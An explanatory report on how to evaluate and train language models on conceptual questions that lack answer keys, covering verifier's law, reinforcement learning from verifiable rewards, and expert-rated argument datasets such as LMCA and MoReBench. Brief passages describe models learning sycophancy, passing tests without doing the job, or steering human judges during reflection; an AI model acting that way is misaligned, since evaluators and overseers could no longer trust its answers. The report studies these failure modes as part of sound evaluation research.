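# Evaluating and improving language models on deliberate reasoning tasks without clear correct answers

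## Why some questions that need careful thought have no answer key

Developers mostly measure how well language models reason by giving them problems in mathematics, programming and science, where a grader can compare the model's answer with a correct one. People also reason, often for longer, about questions where no such comparison is possible, such as whether a moral theory is sound, how badly an objection damages an argument, or which strategy is wise when evidence is limited. Research on this kind of reasoning tries to establish how better answers differ from worse ones, and how to get models to give the better ones.

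In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the solver has to say what the ball costs. If the ball costs x, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so the ball costs 5 cents. Anyone who does the algebra correctly gets the same answer. The answer that first comes to mind, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat alone would then cost $1.10.

Proving a hard theorem can take a mathematician years, but other mathematicians can then check the proof line by line. A computer program can also check it if it is written in a formal language.

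*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) uses an objection to utilitarianism as an example. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. The objection is that the theory struggles if the amounts of welfare are infinite, since adding to an infinite total need not make it larger. This seems solid as far as it goes, but a utilitarian who only ever meant the theory for a finite world can dismiss it. Someone could think for a month about whether the objection is good, reach a careful view, and still have no answer key to check it against.

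### Fast and slow thinking, in people and in models

Psychologists use the bat-and-ball puzzle to distinguish two kinds of thinking. The 10-cent answer comes immediately and without effort, through what they call System 1. Setting up the equation takes time and attention, and they call that kind of thinking System 2. Critics reply that speed, effort, awareness and error do not reliably occur together, so the mind need not contain two systems. Defenders now mostly make a narrower claim, that some mental processes use working memory and others run without it.

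The labels apply only loosely to language models. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and spends roughly the same amount of computation on each. If it has to answer the puzzle immediately, it can use only that small amount of computation. If it first writes out some steps, called a chain of thought, it can use each step to compute the next, so much more computation goes into the final answer. "System 2" in a model therefore means little more than writing a chain of thought before answering.

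At first, users got chains of thought by asking for them. Since 2024, developers have trained models, called reasoning models, to write long ones by default. Early examples were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. The main method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from a verifiable reward, meaning an automatic check such as comparing the final answer with an answer key or running a program against tests.

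Suppose a model writes eight attempts at the bat-and-ball puzzle and three of them end in 5 cents. The check gives those three a score of 1 and the other five a score of 0, so the average is 0.375. In a common form of the method, the update then raises the probability of the attempts that scored above the average and lowers the probability of the rest. The score depends only on the final answer, and nobody reads the reasoning. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as rechecking a sum, become more frequent. If the same procedure runs on the objection to utilitarianism, it produces eight verdicts but has no answer key to score them against.

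### Why the key is missing

How long a question takes to answer does not determine whether it has an answer key. The theorem was the slowest of the three tasks, and it has one of the best checks available. Mathematicians have been trying since 1859 to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are spaced, and they still agree on what would settle it. Other questions take a second to answer and have no key, such as whether a joke is funny.

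Some questions may well have a correct answer that nobody can determine. One example from Cooper and colleagues is whether a given AI system is conscious. No instrument detects consciousness, and a system's descriptions of its own inner life are weak evidence when it learned to write from people who describe theirs.

An unknown answer is a greater obstacle when people also disagree about how to look for it. Mathematicians do not know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they agree on what would settle it. Philosophers who argue about free will disagree about whether common intuitions count as evidence, how much neuroscience matters, and what the term should mean. Applying a disputed method cannot settle a dispute about that method, so their disagreement is more basic than one about the answer.

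Other problems have unclear goals. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, described such problems in a 1973 paper on what he called ill-structured problems. On his account, a well-structured problem has a definite test for proposed solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. An architect designing a house has no such test. The client's wishes are vague and some conflict, and the client and architect often find out what they want by looking at drafts. Simon thought that the line between the two kinds of problem was blurred, and that much of the work of solving an ill-structured problem is giving it a structure.

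Some research tasks resemble the architect's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about using AI systems to do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. It uses the phrase "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement goes wrong systematically. One example is steering a whole body of research, which means judging whether each direction is worth pursuing and whether the collection as a whole is broad enough. Averaging the answers of more judges would help if their mistakes were independent, but it doesn't remove a systematic error that they all share.

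Other questions have answers that come too late. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, includes futurism in this group because someone who has to judge a forecast today can't wait to see what happens. Business strategy is a milder case, since a firm eventually learns whether a plan made money. Even an ordinary empirical claim can have this problem. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population.

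Some questions depend on values, so two people can agree on every fact, reason without error and still reach different answers. In voting theory, for example, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more options can satisfy a certain short list of conditions, each of which looks reasonable on its own. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but it does not settle which condition to give up. A person who cares most about protecting minorities may choose differently from one who cares most about simplicity. Cooper and colleagues make the same distinction between whether a set of voting axioms is inconsistent, which has a checkable answer, and what properties a voting rule ought to have, which does not. People can still reason badly from their own values, for instance by overlooking a consequence they would reject if they noticed it.

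Experts can resolve most of their disagreements through discussion and still have no agreed answer to some questions. While building their collection of rated arguments, Cooper and colleagues had four to six people work alone to score a set of 52 critiques of 19 texts on scales from 0 to 1. The raters then met for seven to eight hours, with instructions to change a score only for a reason and never merely because the others disagreed. The great majority of the large gaps between scores shrank to 0.3 or less, but three stayed large. In one case, the raters still found each other's reading of the text implausible. In another, they disagreed about how compelling a thought experiment felt, and in the third, about whether the text had already allowed for the critique's point.

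Another example from the same project shows how two careful people can come to disagree like this. One text argues that selecting a deaf embryo in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the child from the deaf embryo would otherwise never have existed. Many people find such views attractive, so the critique seems strong at first. But there are also serious philosophical arguments against these views, and a rater who takes them into account will give a lower score. The raters tried to weigh both considerations and did not always agree on the balance. They were a small group working on one project, several of them for months, so strangers would probably have ended with more than three large gaps. A remaining difference of 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1 is not trivial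 either.

Knowing which of these gaps a question has is useful because each is filled differently. A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. An architect can test a design against the client's priorities once the client states some, and discussion clears up misreadings. These methods do little to settle the question of free will.

### When marking takes as long as answering

An answer key lets anybody mark an attempt in seconds because somebody has already done the slow work of solving the problem. Wei describes how this preparation makes the final answer to a competition problem trivial to check, and how a good set of tests lets a marker assess a program without reading the code.

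Without that preparation, the work of checking an answer, compared with the work of producing it, varies greatly between tasks. A finished sudoku takes far less time to check than to fill in. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to verify as to do. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay did. The objection to utilitarianism is closer to the essay. To know whether a model's verdict on it is right, a marker has to work out what the objection claims, whether the theory as stated is exposed to it, and what a defender would reply, which is the same deliberation the model was asked to do. If the marker skips this work, the mark will reflect how the answer reads.

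Under what Wei calls verifier's law, how easily developers can train an AI system to do a task depends on how easily someone can verify the result. He lists five properties that make a task easy to train on.

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking any one solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
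- The check can rank solutions as better and worse, beyond passing or failing them.

The question about utilitarianism does poorly on nearly all of these. People do not agree on what a good answer is. In Cooper and colleagues' project, specialists took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate each critique, even for short texts, so the work does not scale well. Their scores are also noisy, mostly because raters interpret things differently. Only ranking looks feasible, since an expert can often say which of two critiques is better, though not always by how much.

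The law is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wei's main support is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that models have gone on to solve them. But he also observes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. If so, the record contains few hard-to-verify tasks on which the law could have failed. Still, he proposes a plausible mechanism, which is that a network learns fastest when it can take many small steps with a clear signal at each one.

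### Conceptual questions

Questions without a key are a mixed lot, and not all of them reward careful thought. Cooper and colleagues pick out the ones that do with a definition in two parts. A conceptual question is one for which

1. there is no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of resolving the question, and
2. people can make progress by considering and debating arguments.

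Most philosophical questions, including those about ethics, free will and consciousness, have no agreed method for answering them. Other questions may stay open for decades even though experts agree on the method. Mathematicians accept proof as the way to settle whether a fast algorithm exists for splitting numbers into prime factors, and toxicologists know how to investigate whether a certain chemical can cause cancer.

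The second part of the definition excludes some questions that meet the first. For example, nobody knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died, and no accepted method will recover the number, but debating the question would make no progress. Pure matters of taste are excluded for much the same reason. The definition leaves questions on which an argument can be good or bad even though the conclusion stays open.

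Carlsmith reaches a similar category by asking how people evaluate research in a field. In some fields they check whether a number improved; a developer who wants a model to predict text better can measure its errors precisely. In what he calls normal science, they ask looser questions, such as whether an experiment was informative or how well an interpretation fits the other data. He credits the sciences' good record to experiments, which repeatedly test ideas against the world, and to the formal methods of mathematics and logic. Progress slows where either is less available. For example, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and neuroscientists have limited access to living brains.

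Research is conceptual when neither empirical tests nor mathematics can check it at the time it needs judging. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, where people have to rely on arguing and what he calls "thinking about it". The definition depends on how people can check the work, not on the kind of mind needed to produce it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count here because others could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Work can also change category. Some arguments about deceptive AI systems were purely theoretical when researchers first made them and became testable once models were capable enough for the experiments.

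The two definitions mostly agree in practice but differ on some borderline cases. A question about the long-term effects of a diet is not conceptual for Cooper and colleagues, since a clinical trial would answer it, but it scores badly on Wei's list because the trial takes years. Being conceptual is therefore one of several reasons a question can be hard to train on.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, citing the widespread and stubborn disagreement in these fields. Many geologists also rejected continental drift for decades, but ocean-floor surveys in the 1950s and 1960s eventually produced evidence they could not explain away. Philosophers with bad theories seldom face such evidence. He adds that philosophers often agree on which work is of high quality and which objections are forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusions. If so, graders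 have some basis for assessing answers to these questions.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

The lack of an answer key is less serious if evaluating work is easier than generating it, which people have long disputed. The alignment researcher Jan Leike defends this principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using the example of a model that writes a whole code base. People are poor at finding subtle bugs, so they could not evaluate the code reliably on their own. But if a second model claims that a particular line has a bug, checking that claim is much easier than finding the bug.

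A similar principle is well known in computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that many of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But this class is defined by quick checking, and outside it, checking can be harder than solving. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

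Defenders of Leike's side can reasonably answer that someone who commissions a program need not accept every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the buyer can send it back and ask for a plainer one. That works as long as the buyer can tell when something is unclear. It doesn't catch an argument that reads clearly but contains a subtle mistake, and training that rewards a model for pleasing readers reinforces writing such arguments.

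The same dispute came up in the comments on Carlsmith's essay. One commenter argued that ordinary science is full of conceptual work, and gave the example of two published figures for how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the measurements would confirm both. The commenter explained that the shorter figure really measures how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between two cells, and that suspecting this takes conceptual thought. It does, but Carlsmith had defined his category by how claims are evaluated, and experiments can help test this claim once someone has suggested it.

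The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. If a model is asked whether an analysis leaves out anything important and it names an omission, a reader can usually judge whether the omission is real. If it replies that nothing is missing, the reader has no comparable way to confirm this without repeating the whole search. Leike's principle therefore applies only when the model names an omission. Carlsmith answered that, provided the AI system is not deliberately holding things back, this resembles the problem of getting good suggestions from models in any field, including the design of better AI systems, where there is strong commercial pressure to solve it. His answer is a reason to think conceptual work is not uniquely disadvantaged, but it doesn't give readers a way to confirm that nothing is missing. He also accepted that what finally matters is how easy the work is to verify, but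 maintained that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make verification easy.

Leike's principle faces a further difficulty with conceptual questions. Someone can check a model's report of a bug by running the code, but checking its criticism of an argument about ethics means answering another, smaller conceptual question. That question will often be easier than the original because it is narrower, which may be enough to build on, but it isn't guaranteed to be easier.

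### What missing feedback does to models

Training depends on feedback, and so does most of the experimentation around it. Carlsmith distinguishes training directly on an evaluation signal from trying different changes and keeping those that improve the output. He lists several ways these can go wrong when evaluation is poor. The model may learn to appeal to the evaluator's biases, which researchers call sycophancy. It may cheat the measure, for example by writing a program that passes its tests without doing its job. Or the evaluator may be unable to judge the output.

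This explanation implies that models are weaker where nobody can check the answers, and Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that they typically are. Earlier work by Cooper and colleagues also fits the explanation. They found that a model's "thinking" mode made little difference to how it judged critiques, and they guess that training on mathematics and code does not carry over well to conceptual questions. However, Carlsmith finds frontier models already decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and notes that feedback on an argument does not have to wait for a laboratory experiment.

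The 2026 post by Cooper and colleagues cites outside evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. One section of METR's Frontier Risk Report for February to March 2026 is headed "Agents had significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts". But the report describes agents as "exceptionally strong" on problems where progress is easy to verify and they can try many approaches with little effort. The feedback explanation predicts this pattern.

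This is only moderate support, however. Judgement and reliability in long practical tasks overlap only partly with conceptual reasoning, and an agent can be unreliable for reasons unrelated to answer keys. The remark about exceptional strength draws partly on publicly reported anecdotes, although METR calls them consistent with results of its own. The finding also describes the agents of early 2026, and the scores that Cooper and colleagues published that August were still rising at a roughly steady rate. A shortage of feedback evidently has not stopped models from improving at conceptual questions, though it may have slowed them.

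## Deciding what counts as a better answer

Philosophers who disagree about free will can still agree that one paper on the subject is better than another. To measure or train models on such questions, an evaluator has to turn that judgement into a standard. A careless answer will probably do badly on most available standards, but two standards can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. When they do, the choice of standard determines which model looks better and what training on the scores rewards.

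### Two answers about the mind

Suppose a user asks two models whether dualism is true, that is, whether the mind is something more than the physical body. Answer A is no, on the grounds that most philosophers reject dualism and that science has moved on. Answer B is a cautious yes, on the grounds that people can coherently imagine a being physically identical to a human but with no inner experience, which suggests that experience is something extra. Answer B also concedes that what people can imagine may still be impossible, and explains why the argument still has some weight.

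Suppose also that most of the experts on the evaluator's panel reject dualism. An evaluator who checks conclusions against the panel's will mark A right and B wrong, while one who scores the arguments will prefer B. Cooper and colleagues' rubric for their raters covers almost exactly this case. It gives a critique of dualism that only reports what most philosophers think a 0 for strength, because appeals to authority don't count. The remark about science doesn't help A, since it names no finding and gives no reason why one would count against dualism.

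Both rankings are defensible. Agreement among people who have studied a question is some evidence about the answer, so a user who only wants a best guess may be right to take the one in A, though they could have found it in a survey. A user who wants to work out what to think gets more from B, even if dualism is false.

### Six standards compared

Expert conclusions and argument quality are two of at least six standards that an evaluator could use.

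| Standard | What it catches | What it misses | How a bad answer can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with experts' conclusions | Views that almost no informed person holds | The reasoning, and minority views with good support | It gives the majority view for a bad reason, or for none |
| Quality of the arguments | Fallacies, irrelevant points, obvious objections left unanswered | Whether the conclusion is true, and considerations the rater hasn't thought of either | Fluent prose hides the weak step |
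| Coherence | Contradictions, and verdicts that change with irrelevant wording | False views that fit together | It applies one bad principle to every case |
| Later outcomes on related questions | Overconfidence, and methods with a poor record | Questions of value, which no outcome settles | It comes from a good forecaster whose skill does not carry over |
| What competent judges would endorse after longer reflection | Claims that appeal at first and fail under scrutiny | Anything the judges would need more time or knowledge to see | It steers the judges while they reflect |
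| Whether the answer helps a person judge better | Answers that are correct but useless to the reader | Sound answers that the reader cannot follow | It leaves the reader more confident and no more accurate |

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, points out that people who study the future can collect short-range forecasts, or old ones whose date has passed, and see which methods did well. Philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets this kind of feedback. Opinion may settle over the decades, but that doesn't show that it settled on the right answer. A good forecasting record is therefore evidence of how well someone reasons about ethics only to the extent that forecasting and ethics draw on the same abilities. Carlsmith thinks they partly do, and mentions calibration (whether claims given a 70% probability come true about 70% of the time) and humility.

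Helping a person judge better is the standard closest to why people ask these questions. But applying it requires knowing whether the person's judgement improved, and evaluators need one of the other standards to determine that. Researchers who study debate, where models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, can avoid this problem by choosing questions with known answers and counting how often the judge gets them right. Evaluators can't do this for philosophy. Cooper and colleagues share the debate researchers' assumption that arguments help people decide, and support it by observing that people look for arguments when making up their minds on philosophical topics. This is evidence that people find arguments useful, but it doesn't show that arguments lead them to better conclusions. Cooper and colleagues also remark that in philosophy the only clear alternative is not using AI at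 all.

### The trouble with matching verdicts

In practice, evaluators mostly judge models by their conclusions. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate how well language models handle moral questions. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgements with a reference, such as the answers of experts or crowd workers. Only 28 tested whether a model's judgements were consistent, and 10 tested whether they fell within reasonable bounds.

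Snoswell and colleagues think moral ground truth is unattainable except in extreme cases. They follow the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about many moral questions. An evaluator could combine many people's judgements into one reference answer, but different methods of combining them give different results, and the combined answers can contradict each other even when each person's own judgements are consistent.

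For example, suppose three people consider whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments. Ann believes that pigs suffer much as humans do and that such suffering would make the experiments wrong, so she concludes that the experiments are wrong. Ben agrees that pigs suffer this way but thinks it doesn't make the experiments wrong. Carla agrees that such suffering would make the experiments wrong but doesn't believe pigs suffer that way. Ben and Carla both conclude that the experiments are acceptable. The group therefore holds, by two votes to one each time, that pigs suffer much as humans do, that such suffering would make the experiments wrong, and that the experiments are not wrong. A model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

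Snoswell and colleagues propose that models should be reasonable, as people in a diverse society expect each other to be. On their account, a reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, backs them with adequate reasons, and treats morally similar cases alike. Any mistakes it makes are reasonable ones. People can cooperate with such an agent without sharing its views, because they can predict how it will respond to a given reason.

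We can predict a model's next verdict from its stated reasons only if those reasons produced the last one. Suppose a model says a lie was wrong because it broke a promise, but it would have condemned the lie anyway and added whatever justification sounded best. Its next verdict may then not depend on promises at all. None of the 69 papers investigated whether models' justifications were the basis of their verdicts. Twenty-seven assessed the quality of the justifications, but Snoswell and colleagues say many of those assessments relied on nominal checks or on raters' subjective impressions.

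Snoswell and colleagues also object that, with one possible exception, the papers gave models neat scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They liken this to doing 99% of the work and testing the model on the rest. A person who asks for advice may leave out the fact that matters most, so part of giving a better answer is noticing what to ask. Only three of the papers tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information.

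Reasonableness works better for rejecting bad answers than for ranking good ones. One reasonable answer can be far more insightful than another, and a model could meet the requirement by giving bland, moderate verdicts. People can also dispute which answers are reasonable. Someone who thinks eating meat is a grave wrong may not accept the permissive view as reasonable. Still, people can probably agree on a range of acceptable answers more often than on a single verdict.

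### The case for judging arguments

Cooper and colleagues built their dataset on the idea that people can evaluate arguments about conceptual questions more easily, and with less dispute, than the conclusions. They add that an argument is easier to evaluate in the context of the surrounding claims and replies, and sometimes easier to evaluate on one dimension at a time, such as how central it is to the issue.

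Their example is a conversation in which Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob considers two possible objections. One is the trolley problem. Many people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but wrong to push a person in front of it to save the same five. The consequences are alike, so people's different reactions suggest that consequences are not all that matters. The other objection concerns infinite amounts of welfare.

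An observer can say a lot about these objections without deciding whether utilitarianism is true. Both are sensible if Alice has not addressed them, but context can weaken them. The infinity objection becomes nearly irrelevant if she limits her theory to a finite world, and a bare statement of the trolley objection becomes weak if she admits that utilitarianism has counterintuitive results. Judging one dimension at a time also helps, because each objection is better in a different respect. The trolley objection is more central to utilitarianism, but the infinity objection is easier to make solid because the trolley objection will always depend on intuition. Someone asked only which objection was better overall would have to weigh centrality against solidity.

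Cooper and colleagues admit that these claims are hard to justify theoretically, and offer empirical support instead. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, yet both sides often acknowledge the same arguments as important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. However, it is easier to agree that an argument is important than to agree on how strong it is. A case from their own ratings is stronger evidence, because raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views on whether its conclusion was right. But this was a single critique, and the raters did not score conclusions, so we can't tell how much more they would have disagreed about those.

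Disagreements among the raters also support the point about context. Many arose because raters could not tell from a short text what background knowledge to assume, or whether the writer had already allowed for the objection. The advantage of separate dimensions is less certain. Raters often disagreed about whether a critique was a strong attack on a minor claim or a weak attack on a major one, so Cooper and colleagues compare scores using only the product of strength and centrality.

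*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) tests the main claim more directly. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas, with criteria written by experts in moral philosophy for scoring the reasoning. For each of 30 dilemmas with two possible actions, one group of experts wrote about 500 words of good reasoning in favour of an action chosen at random, and a second group did the same for the other action. A language model then scored the texts against the criteria. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.56).

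This suggests that people can write criteria that reward good reasoning for either conclusion, but the evidence is limited, partly because 30 dilemmas is a small sample. Comparing group averages could also hide bias within individual dilemmas. If the criteria for each dilemma favoured one of the actions, random assignment would have spread that advantage about evenly between the two groups, and their averages would still have matched. Measuring the gap between the two texts on each dilemma would have been a stricter test.

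In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate what a model values from how well it reasons, since a model can match human attitudes without being able to derive a verdict from a principle. They took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three moral theories and asked models to supply either the conclusion from the premises or the premises from the conclusion. The scoring penalized both missing and surplus claims, and twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51 out of 1.

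Much of the shortfall came from the format of the answers. If the expected claim was that deception and promise-breaking are wrong, a model that listed these as two claims could score 0. When the researchers told the models how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions rose from 0.51 to 0.66. Models often did as well without the source passage, so they may have been recalling famous arguments. There was also no human baseline. Grading arguments instead of verdicts removes one source of error, but the scores can still reflect something other than reasoning, such as formatting or recall.

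Judging an argument can also require judging a conclusion. If a text depends entirely on the claim that God exists, and a critique simply denies it, a rater has to take a side on whether God exists to score the critique. Cooper and colleagues accept this, and found that it caused much less disagreement than different readings of the texts did.

### What people would endorse on reflection

High scores for arguments are valuable only if they lead to a worthwhile goal. Carlsmith suggests that this goal may be what he calls human-like philosophy, meaning the sort humans would endorse on reflection. On his account, part of philosophers' work is extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with general principles and revise either when the two conflict, until they reach a fit known as reflective equilibrium. For example, a person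 might at first think that eating meat is fine but later reject it because of a principle they find they cannot give up.

Carlsmith says "human-like" instead of "correct" because he thinks some of these questions may have no objectively correct answer. For instance, there may be no single right way to extend existing moral practice to the use of pigs in medical experiments, and even people who share a value system could refine its concepts differently. They may still care a great deal that such questions are settled by their method, because it is theirs. If this is right, teaching a model ethics is more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics. Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that the philosophy humans would endorse is also objectively true.

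One objection is that humans also differ from each other, and might still do so after any amount of reflection. Carlsmith replies that asking whose philosophy a model should follow has the same structure as asking whom it should be aligned to. He takes no position on either question, beyond assuming that the answer is a human or a set of humans. This keeps his account consistent, but it doesn't help an evaluator when two groups of thoughtful people want opposite scores.

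Nobody can observe the result of reflection that hasn't happened, so this standard needs a proxy. One option is to give raters more time, more arguments and a chance to discuss, then check how well their quick ratings predicted their considered ones, as Cooper and colleagues did with part of their dataset. Considered ratings improve on first impressions, but a few hours of discussion still leaves out much of what a person might eventually come to think.

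A harder problem is that an answer can influence the people who assess it. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that can foresee which view people will reach under each way of explaining a question. Their later endorsement then depends partly on which explanation it chooses. An evaluator would want to count only reflection free of manipulation. But Carlsmith thinks philosophers don't understand well where manipulation begins, so applying this standard requires answering one of the contested questions it was supposed to help with.

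### Can one answer be better if none is true?

Some questions without an answer key, such as those about consciousness, may still have a true answer. This partly answers the objection that if a question has no true answer, no response to it can be better than another, and the scores measure nothing.

But the objection also fails for many questions that really have no true answer, because the reasoning can still contain mistakes. One text in Cooper and colleagues' dataset is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

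A weak critique in the dataset objects that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports a belief, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. A strong critique finds the moral claim in the other premise, because calling all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs. Three raters scored the weak critique between 0 and 0.05 overall and the strong one between 0.95 and 1. A rater can tell which critique is better without deciding whether there are any moral truths, but an evaluator who looked only at verdicts could not, because both critiques reject the same argument.

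A more careful sceptic can accept all this and still say that answers can't be ranked once the mistakes are gone and only intuitions or values remain. For example, one text argues that lack of money does not make people less free, because only active interference by others does. A critique of it compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removes their legs just after birth, and argues that it is odd to say the first person is free to walk and the second is not. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, and they still disagreed after discussion because they differed on how compelling the comparison was.

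The careful sceptic may well be right about cases like this. If so, the proper result is a partial ranking, in which some answers are clearly better than others and some pairs cannot be ranked. Evaluators who give every answer a single score hide which pairs those are. They can recover some of this information by ignoring small gaps in score, or by giving more weight to comparisons on which raters clearly agree.

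### Whose taste do the experts record?

Experts who agree may only share the same tastes. Cooper made about two thirds of the ratings in the dataset. Of the 53 experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench*, about 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Philosophers trained in one tradition may prefer short, explicit arguments with tidy counterexamples, and a model trained on their scores would learn that preference along with the reasoning.

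The projects have some protection against this. Chiu and colleagues had a second expert review each list of criteria. Cooper and colleagues told raters to consider what the average person would find intuitive as well as their own reaction. Their raters agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views of its conclusion, which is a small sign that they were not simply rewarding their own side. They could still share a taste, since philosophers on opposite sides of a debate often have the same training. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results.

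In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) tried to measure how much the experts' preferences lowered models' scores on *MoReBench*. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without being tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had one model check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the set against that rule and rewrite those that broke it, and another model review the changes. In the end, 44% of the criteria were changed. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3 out of 100, which suggests that many reasonable answers had lost points under the original criteria for arguing differently.

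The size of that effect is uncertain because models decided which criteria were too narrow, and GPT-5.4 both proposed the rewrites and was one of the models scored. The looser criteria also narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11.7 points to 7.6, and Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but it could equally mean that the new criteria were too easy to satisfy. Broadening criteria to avoid enforcing one school's approach risks passing answers that mention every consideration without weighing them.

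## Collecting expert ratings of arguments and scoring models against them

Scoring a model's judgement of arguments requires reliable human judgements for comparison. Cooper and colleagues collected these for conceptual questions in the dataset now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Each item pairs a position (a text that makes or argues for a claim) with a critique of it that at least one expert has rated. The model reads both texts and rates the critique, and the evaluator measures how far its rating differs from the expert's.

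### Earlier collections of rated arguments

Cooper and colleagues trace argument ratings back to a 2016 dataset by Habernal and Gurevych and to several that IBM built around 2020 for Project Debater, its system for debating people. Each item has a claim and an argument for or against it. Crowd workers either gave an argument a single score or chose the better of two. The arguments are only one or two sentences long, which is enough to state a reason but rarely to develop it or answer a reply.

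Crowd workers' scores also tend to reflect what persuades an ordinary reader. For example, the weak critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which wrongly objects that a premise already contains an "ought", might get fairly high scores from people who considered it for only a few seconds.

Some later collections use longer texts. DebateBench contains transcripts of competitive debates and the scores that debate judges gave each speech. VivesDebate is similar, but its debates are machine-translated from Catalan and all concern whether surrogacy should be legal. The LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, asks which of several statements, if true, would refute an argument. These questions have an answer key because test-takers only have to judge what would follow from each statement, not whether it is true. Cooper and colleagues adapted a few items from each of these sources, but most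 of LMCA comes from elsewhere.

### Where the texts come from

The dataset paper, dated September 2025, describes 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. Of the positions, 168 came from books, 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums, and 41 from volunteers' philosophy coursework. Another 68 were written mostly by models, and the rest were handwritten or came from other datasets. The topics include ethics, philosophy of mind, politics, decision theory and AI safety.

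Models wrote about half of the critiques (478). To find difficult ones, the researchers had models write a large number, had their best model judges rate them all, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed most. If one judge gives a critique 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, at least one is badly wrong, so the critique is probably hard to rate. The researchers also added some critiques that the best judges rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. A person made the final selection in both cases.

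This method finds hard items with little effort, but it makes the dataset harder for some models than for others. A critique selected because one judge misjudged it is difficult for that judge, and perhaps for closely related models, but an unrelated model might find it easy.

The raters worked from a long rubric. In the early stages they could see who or what had written each critique, as well as tags attached to each item, but the researchers hid this information after realising that it might influence the scores. Hiding the source had a limited effect, since raters could often recognise a model's writing anyway.

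Some ratings took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a release note from the same group. Even at ten minutes each, rating all 951 critiques once would take one person about 160 hours. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and five other people gave second opinions, contributing between 25 and 211 ratings each.

When experts' ratings differed widely, they discussed the critique, and anyone who had overlooked something could add a new rating with an explanation. Cooper also reviewed the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model judges, and could revise them. The dataset keeps both the original and revised ratings, so researchers can measure how much the revisions mattered.

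### Seven scores for each critique

Raters give every critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much damage the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down its meaning after some effort |
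| Dead weight | What share of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The definitions are more exact than the names suggest. For example, suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is. Z then has a 75% chance of being true. A critique that attacks only X would, if it succeeded, lower that chance to 50%. This removes a third of the original 75%, so the critique's centrality is about 1/3.

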